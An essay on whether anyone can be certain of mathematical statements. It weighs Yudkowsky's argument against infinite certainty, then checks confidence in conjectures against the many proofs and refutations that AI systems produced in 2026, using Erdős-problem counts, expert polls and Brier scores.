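Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that nobody should be completely certain of a theorem, or even of 2 + 2 = 4. In *Infinite Certainty* he accepts that 2 + 2 is always exactly 4, but he separates that fact from how confident a person can be in it. Someone who claims 99.99% confidence is claiming that they could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He thinks people might manage this for 2 + 2 = 4 but not for "53 is prime", if each statement had to be of a different kind. Claiming 99.9999% means making a million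 such statements with one mistake, which would take a year of talking. A credence of 1 allows no mistakes in any number of statements. Bayes' rule also can't lower a credence of 1, so a person who was certain of a flawed proof could never come to doubt it.

*Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain That 53 Is Prime* is a 2013 reply on LessWrong that defends the claim in its title. If 53 weren't prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so only 2, 3, 5 and 7 need checking, and none of them divides it. Anyone can repeat this check in a few seconds. Yudkowsky's long list also measures something slightly different from confidence in one statement. The mistakes on it would mostly be among the harder items, so a person who made one could still be right to trust the easiest items more than the list as a whole.

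Other critics look for statements that nobody could doubt. One commenter proposes the law of non-contradiction, that a statement and its negation can't both be true, because probability theory itself depends on it. Another proposes the statement that something exists. Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that people can feel certain and still be wrong, even about logic. They have a point about people, but the critics' view fits the ordinary rules of probability, which give every logical truth a probability of 1. Yudkowsky quotes Rafal Smigrodski's suggestion that people can be slightly unsure even of the concepts behind Bayes' rule and still use it.

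If a text is a valid proof, its theorem has probability 1, and human error doesn't change that. In the formula for v and t, all the doubt is in v, the probability that the text is a valid proof. The value of v can come very close to 1 for the primality of 53 or the Riemann hypothesis, but is about two thirds for a paper that reached Bergman.

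## How often have believed conjectures turned out false?

People were confident of both the Riemann hypothesis and the unit distance conjecture, but only the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be true. AI systems settled so many old conjectures in 2026 that anyone can now check both views against a long list of outcomes, although the list isn't a fair sample of all conjectures.

### The evidence for the Riemann hypothesis

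The zeros that matter in the Riemann hypothesis have real parts between 0 and 1. Riemann suggested in 1859 that the real part is always 1/2. He called this "very probable" in a passage that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and added that he had set aside the search for a proof after a few brief attempts.

The most direct evidence came from computers. By 2021 David Platt and Timothy Trudgian had confirmed that roughly the first 12 trillion zeros are on the line. The method counts the zeros in two ways. The first is to count sign changes on the line, where a rescaled version of the zeta function takes only real values and so must pass through a zero whenever it changes sign. The second is to use a separate formula for the total number of zeros in the strip up to the same height. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, so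 a counterexample would leave the first count at least two short of the second.

A search of this length raises a credence of 0.5 to only 0.70 under the slow prior used earlier for Goldbach's conjecture, but to 0.95 under the fast prior. Choosing between the two priors required other evidence.

Some of it came from an analogue of the hypothesis in which arithmetic uses only remainders on division by a prime p. There the hypothesis limits how many solutions an equation can have. For y² = x³ + 1, for example, the number of solutions must be within 2√p of p when p is above 3. With p = 7 there are 11 solutions, which is within the allowed range of 2 to 12. Helmut Hasse proved the analogue for equations of this type in the 1930s, and André Weil extended it to all curves in the 1940s.

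The Möbius function provided a random model. It is 1 or −1 for the numbers Mertens sorted, depending on whether their count of prime factors is even or odd, and 0 for those he left out. Let M(x) be the sum of its values up to x. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every ε > 0,

**|M(x)| < x^(1/2 + ε) for all large enough x**

If coin tosses decided the signs, M(x) would usually be about as large as √x, and this condition would hold with probability 1. Mertens's conjecture failed because it set a slightly stricter limit, so its failure didn't refute the Riemann hypothesis.

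Some mathematicians still doubted the Riemann hypothesis. J. E. Littlewood wrote in 1962 that he believed it to be false and saw no evidence for it. He had proved that li(x) sometimes underestimates the number of primes up to x, so he knew that a pattern in the primes could hold for a long time before failing. Alan Turing ran one of the first computer searches in 1950, hoping to find a zero off the critical line. Aleksandar Ivić collected several objections in *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis* (2003).

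One of them was a near miss that D. H. Lehmer had found. At a height of about 7,005, two zeros on the line are only a twenty-fourth of the usual distance apart, so the function barely crosses zero before turning back. If it had turned back before reaching zero, the hypothesis would have been false. But the near miss was unremarkable, because the distances between computed zeros closely follow a pattern from random matrix theory, which predicts about 0.5 pairs this close among the first 6,700 zeros.

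Another objection involved a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had studied. It has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function, but some of its zeros are off the line. This is a good reason to think that symmetry alone couldn't prove the hypothesis. It is only weak evidence that the hypothesis is false, because the function, unlike the zeta function and Weil's analogues, can't be written as a product over the primes.

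Opinions therefore ranged from Littlewood's disbelief to Gowers's suggested confidence of at least 90%, with Odlyzko agnostic. Two results in 2026 came close to the hypothesis before Alpöge proved it. In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. This should hardly have changed anyone's confidence in the hypothesis, because a single pair of zeros off the line would refute it without affecting that share.

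The quasi-Riemann result of October was better evidence. It excluded zeros from a quarter of the strip, where the real part is above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Suppose someone had a credence of 0.9 in the Riemann hypothesis and thought that, if it was false, there was a 30% chance of a zero in the excluded part. Their credence should have risen to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7), or about 0.93.

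The proof of this result surprised mathematicians much more than its truth did. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of it as "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He advised against being sure, and woke the next morning to news of Alpöge's proof. Many people who had been right about whether the hypothesis was true misjudged when someone would prove it.

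### Beliefs that failed in 2026

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Zucker notes in *You Should Do a Breakthrough* that it was number 16 on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century.

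On 19 July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample that Claude had found. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map has no inverse, because it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). One of them is (0, 0, −1/4). The other two both have z = 13/2, with x = 1 and y = −3/2 in one case and x = −1 and y = 3/2 in the other. Leaving any extra coordinates unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension, but the two-dimensional case needs a separate argument.

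Belief in this conjecture was mixed, although Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* defined a conjecture as something mathematicians believe to be true. Many people had claimed to prove it, but all their proofs had mistakes. Arno van den Essen, who spent much of his career on it, titled a 1997 paper *To Believe or Not to Believe*. The evidence in its favour was also limited. Stuart Wang had proved it for polynomials of degree 2, and T. T. Moh had confirmed it up to degree 100, but only in two dimensions.

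Mathematicians had studied where the Jacobian conjecture could fail. In 1982 Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright proved that if it was false in any dimension, it failed for some map of degree 3, perhaps in a much higher dimension. A search could therefore be limited to degree 3, but the result didn't make a counterexample less likely. Alpöge's counterexample is a map of degree 7 in three dimensions. A general map of that kind has 360 coefficients, so nobody could have found the counterexample by trying all the possibilities.

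The unit distance conjecture had more support. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. He showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. OpenAI wrote that mathematicians had "widely believed" this for decades, in an announcement that tedsanders shared on Hacker News as *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*. OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its models had refuted the conjecture, as described in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). For infinitely many n, some arrangement gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0.

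The main evidence for the conjecture was that nobody had found a better arrangement than the grid. Computer experiments couldn't have helped much, because the grid's advantage changes so slowly. The quantity 1/log log n falls from about 0.38 for a million points to 0.18 for 10^100 points, which is hard to distinguish from a quantity that levels off above 0.

People had looked for ways Erdős's conjecture might fail. Since 1984 they had known that the number of pairs grows no faster than n^(4/3), so any exponent between 1 and 4/3 remained possible. In 2005 Pavel Valtr found another way to measure distance in the plane for which n^(4/3) is the right rate. A proof of the conjecture would therefore have had to use a property of ordinary distance that Valtr's lacks, just as a proof of the four colour theorem has to use something that isn't true on a doughnut. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model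 Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture.

Warren Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that on any solid with n flat faces in d dimensions, you can get from any corner to any other by walking along at most n − d edges. For an ordinary cube this limit is 6 − 3 = 3, which is the number of edges between opposite corners. Francisco Santos refuted the conjecture in 2010 with a solid in 43 dimensions. His counterexample left open the weaker polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that the number of edges needed never exceeds some fixed power of n.

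The weaker conjecture looked safe because known solids broke Hirsch's limit by only a few per cent. But the best proven limit, which goes back to Gil Kalai and Daniel Kleitman, grew faster than every fixed power of n. In 2010 Kalai started an open online project to attack the problem. In November 2026 he reported on his blog that the conjecture was false, after OpenAI released a refutation verified in Lean.

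The belief about multiplication was the hardest to test by experiment. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a much faster method and conjectured that the fastest possible method takes about n log n steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached that speed in 2019. Harvey noted in October 2026 that people had widely believed n log n to be the limit.

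Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI's new multiplication method takes about n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps, "give or take some 9's". Apart from constant factors, this saves less than one part in a trillion over n log n for numbers with 10^18 digits, so nobody could have noticed the possibility by timing programs. There was a theoretical reason to believe n log n was the limit, because Peyman Afshani and colleagues had proved in 2019 that circuits can't beat it if a certain conjecture about sending data through networks is true. Without that assumption, nobody had ruled out a method that takes a number of steps proportional to n.

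People believed the last three conjectures largely because no one had built anything better, but in each case there was a known gap between what had been built and what had been proved impossible. Goldbach's conjecture is also supported by a random model, which Gowers (2026) says in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* gives him a good understanding of why it is true. No comparable model supported the belief that the grid was the best arrangement of points. Someone who asked where each conjecture could fail therefore had a reason to be less confident of Erdős's than of Goldbach's, without knowing whether either was true.

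### Weak beliefs and mistaken doubts

A conjecture can be refuted without having been widely believed. In August 2026 OpenAI constructed a group that isn't sofic, meaning roughly that no sequence of finite rearrangements imitates it ever more closely. Nobody had found such a group before, but Gowers doubts that many experts strongly believed all groups were sofic. He thinks mathematicians often stop seeing any particular reason for a statement to be true after many attempts to prove it have failed.

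The same release settled a question about how large a network of points can be when every pair is joined by a line in one of k colours and no triangle is all one colour. The maximum size grows faster than exponentially with k. Many people, including some specialists, had expected exponential growth, but Gowers, who had worked on the problem, had weakly expected the faster growth.

People who wait for a published answer can still come to believe something false, as happened with the six-dimensional sphere. Mathematicians had wondered since 1947 whether they could cover it with smoothly fitting patches described by complex numbers. An influential 1996 paper claimed that this was impossible. In August 2026 Alpöge, working with Claude, found a way to do it, and Quanta Magazine reports that people now think the earlier paper is wrong.

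People were also too doubtful of some true statements. According to the Unique Games Conjecture, even when 99% of a system of simple equations can be satisfied at once, finding a solution that satisfies just 1% of them is as hard as any problem in NP. OpenAI's October release included a proof. Aaronson says it vindicated his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had never doubted the conjecture although many of her colleagues had. He contrasts it with another newly proved conjecture, that random choices don't help programs with very little memory, which nobody had seriously doubted.

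In the same release, OpenAI answered a question from 2007. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked whether a suitable table of yes-or-no answers would let a quantum computer carry out any quantum operation quickly. The answer is yes, which is "the opposite of what most of us expected".

### Counting proofs and refutations

The best available count comes from Thomas Bloom's website on the problems Erdős posed. Willems gives the figures for 17 October 2026 in *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

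| Status | Problems |
|---|---|
| Proved | 336 |
| Disproved | 139 |
| Solved in some other way | 101 |
| Open or unresolved | 645 |

Of the 475 problems with a yes-or-no outcome, people or AI systems had proved about 71% and disproved 29%. The solutions span many decades, so these figures don't show how AI systems alone have done.

They also don't record what Erdős believed. Bloom explains in *Erdős Problem #143* that the site marks a problem as proved when someone has solved it "in the affirmative". But some of the problems began as open questions, and asking the opposite question would move them from one row to the other. Small differences in wording matter too. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a problem about the density of a set of numbers. An AI agent disproved the statement under one definition of density and proved it under another.

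The 645 unresolved problems could also change the result. If they all had yes-or-no answers, the proved share could end up anywhere from 30%, if all were false, to 88%, if all were true.

OpenAI's release of October 2026 is harder to use because it gives no exact figure for how many conjectures turned out to be true. Leech and colleagues count 372 problems in it, of which OpenAI considered 63% fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. They classify 78 results (21%) as counterexamples. The other 79% aren't all proofs of conjectures, because a general argument can also show that a conjecture is false.

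### How the solved problems were chosen

An AI company or an amateur can choose problems that are likely to have counterexamples, and refutations found this way are weak evidence about conjectures in general. Zucker describes how Matty Hempstead refuted a graph theory conjecture in July 2026 by giving ChatGPT a list of conjectures and asking it to pick one and find a counterexample. Because he asked only for a counterexample, the attempt could have refuted a conjecture but not proved one. Many of the conjectures on the list came from a computer program, so refuting one didn't necessarily contradict anyone's considered opinion.

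Dmitry Rybin made a similar request when he refuted the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, which concerns the cost of sending goods through a network without splitting them. He told the model to construct a counterexample and rejected its partial results until it did. The Algorithmic Bridge lists this conjecture alongside Maxwell's 153-year-old conjecture about electric charges, which was refuted a week later. Such lists omit the people who asked for a counterexample and didn't get one.

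OpenAI has also not published most of its failures. Its October release came from about 4,000 problems, so about nine in ten attempts produced nothing that OpenAI published. After the ten results of August, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to avoid this bias by choosing 68 conjectures in advance and accepting either a proof or a disproof. The best of five AI models settled 3% of them on a budget of $300 per problem, and the other four settled none.

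Refutations may also be easier to find than proofs. In a post about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, collected by Planet Musings (2026), the physicist Matt Strassler wrote that finding a counterexample is much easier than proving that there are none. This is plausible for the Jacobian conjecture, whose counterexample fits on three lines. It is less clear for Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to find a case in which the solution breaks down, and the resulting proof is very hard to read.

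In his August essay, Gowers noticed that the most famous problems AI systems had solved until then were nearly all cases of finding an example or a counterexample. But he doubts that the logical form explains this, because almost any result can be restated as the existence of something. Vinogradov's theorem, for instance, can be stated as the existence of a number beyond which every odd number is a sum of three primes, yet nobody would call that number a counterexample.

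Gowers himself suggests that AI systems know a great deal of mathematics and can try a huge number of ideas that people would consider unpromising. This suits some ways of finding examples well, such as testing all the standard objects or choosing one at random. He thought people were still better at problems where they have to judge early which approaches are worth pursuing. The October release, two months later, included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and many other general theorems, so the early tendency towards counterexamples may have been temporary.

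The effect of easier refutations can be estimated for the Erdős problems. Suppose that a false statement is r times as likely to be settled as a true one. Dividing the number of refutations by r corrects for this, so

**share of false statements = (139/r) / (336 + 139/r)**

If r is 1, the share is 29%. It drops to 17% if false statements are twice as likely to be settled as true ones, and rises to 45% if they are half as likely. Nobody knows r for these problems, so we can conclude little more from the count than that false statements are common.

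Conjectures that fail early rarely become famous, so famous conjectures are more likely to be true than conjectures in general. But the famous ones that are false were hard to refute, and they can last a long time. The Jacobian conjecture lasted 87 years and the unit distance conjecture 80.

In a 2020 blog post called *What if they are all wrong?*, Igor Pak argued that mathematicians should put more effort into looking for disproofs of conjectures. Because they treat conjectures as goals, they can spend years trying to prove a false one. Pak later followed his own advice with the bunkbed conjecture.

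Pak's argument affects how much weight an unsuccessful search deserves. If people believe a conjecture, few of them look for counterexamples, and the lack of one then seems to confirm their belief. Suppose a serious search would find a counterexample to a false conjecture half the time, but a half-hearted one only 5% of the time. Finding none should raise someone's credence in the conjecture from 0.9 to about 0.95 after the serious search, but only to 0.905 after the half-hearted one. The outcomes since then don't support the extreme possibility in Pak's title, but they do support his advice to look for counterexamples.

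### What polls of experts measure

The computer scientist William Gasarch asked researchers three times whether P equals NP.

| Year | P ≠ NP | P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 61% | 9% |
| 2012 | 83% | 9% |
| 2019 | 88% | 12% |

In 2002, 22% of respondents said they didn't know, and hardly anyone gave that answer in the later polls. The majority expecting P ≠ NP therefore grew mostly because people who would once have had no opinion now had one, or because different people replied, rather than because people changed sides. Among those Gasarch classed as experts in 2019, 99% expected P ≠ NP.

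These percentages measure how many respondents gave each answer, not how confident they were. If every respondent thought P ≠ NP had a 60% chance of being true, they would all answer P ≠ NP and the result would be 100%. A result of 88% could come from a group in which everyone was certain, with 88% sure of P ≠ NP and the rest sure of the opposite. The respondents also read the same papers and learn from one another, so a hundred agreeing answers provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

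A poll would be more useful if it asked experts how likely they thought each of many conjectures was to be true. People could then see how many of the conjectures rated 90% likely turned out to be true.

### Scoring the two views

The Brier score is a standard way to grade forecasts. For each conjecture, it is the square of the difference between the forecaster's credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A credence of 0.5 always scores 0.25, while a credence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the conjecture is true and 0.81 if it is false.

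If a forecaster gives every conjecture the same credence c and a share q of them are true, the average cost is

**q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²**

For c = 0.9 this is 0.81 − 0.8q, which is below 0.25 only when q is above 0.7. In general, the higher of two fixed credences does better only if the share of true conjectures is above the average of the two credences. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore helps only if more than 94.5% of the conjectures are true.

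On the 475 settled Erdős problems, with q at about 0.707, the results are very close to that limit.

| Credence in every statement | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.207 |
| 0.9 | 0.244 |
| 0.99 | 0.287 |

Someone who was nearly certain of every conjecture they heard about would have done worse here than someone who gave each one even odds, and someone with a confidence of 0.9 would have done only slightly better than even odds. A confidence of 0.7 does best of the four, but choosing it requires the final count, which nobody had in advance.

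Under the counterexample view, credence varies from one conjecture to another, so any advantage it has must come from telling safer conjectures from riskier ones. Suppose someone could divide a set of conjectures into two equal groups, with 95% true in one and 46% in the other. Using those figures as credences would reduce the average squared error to about 0.15, although the overall share of true conjectures would still be about 71%. Someone who sorted the conjectures badly could do worse than someone who gave them all a credence of 0.7.

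Giving every conjecture even odds can also score worse than another forecast, no matter which conjectures are true. Adamczewski and Bloom's list has three conjectures about how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly 1 apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each conjecture names one of these, so exactly one is true, assuming the usual axioms settle the question. Giving each a probability of 0.5 produces a total squared error of 0.75. A forecaster with no opinion about which is true can reduce this to 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.67, by giving each a probability of one third.

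Someone who suspends belief or gives the widest possible range states no single probability, so they can't be graded with the Brier score. They avoid a penalty for being wrong about the Jacobian conjecture but also get no credit for the Riemann hypothesis.

The results that made the news in 2026 are an unfair test of mathematicians' judgement, because Aaronson picked them out as especially interesting, and a surprising result is more likely to interest people. Someone might have given 0.95 to the conjecture about programs with little memory, 0.5 to Unique Games, 0.8 to a negative answer on quantum operations and 0.9 to n log n being the limit for multiplication. Their average penalty would be about 0.43, much worse than a coin toss, but these credences are guesses made after the event. A fairer test would fix the list beforehand, as Adamczewski and Bloom did, and record people's credences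 before anyone knows the answers. It would still have to wait until the difficult problems are settled, because the conjectures settled first might be mostly false.
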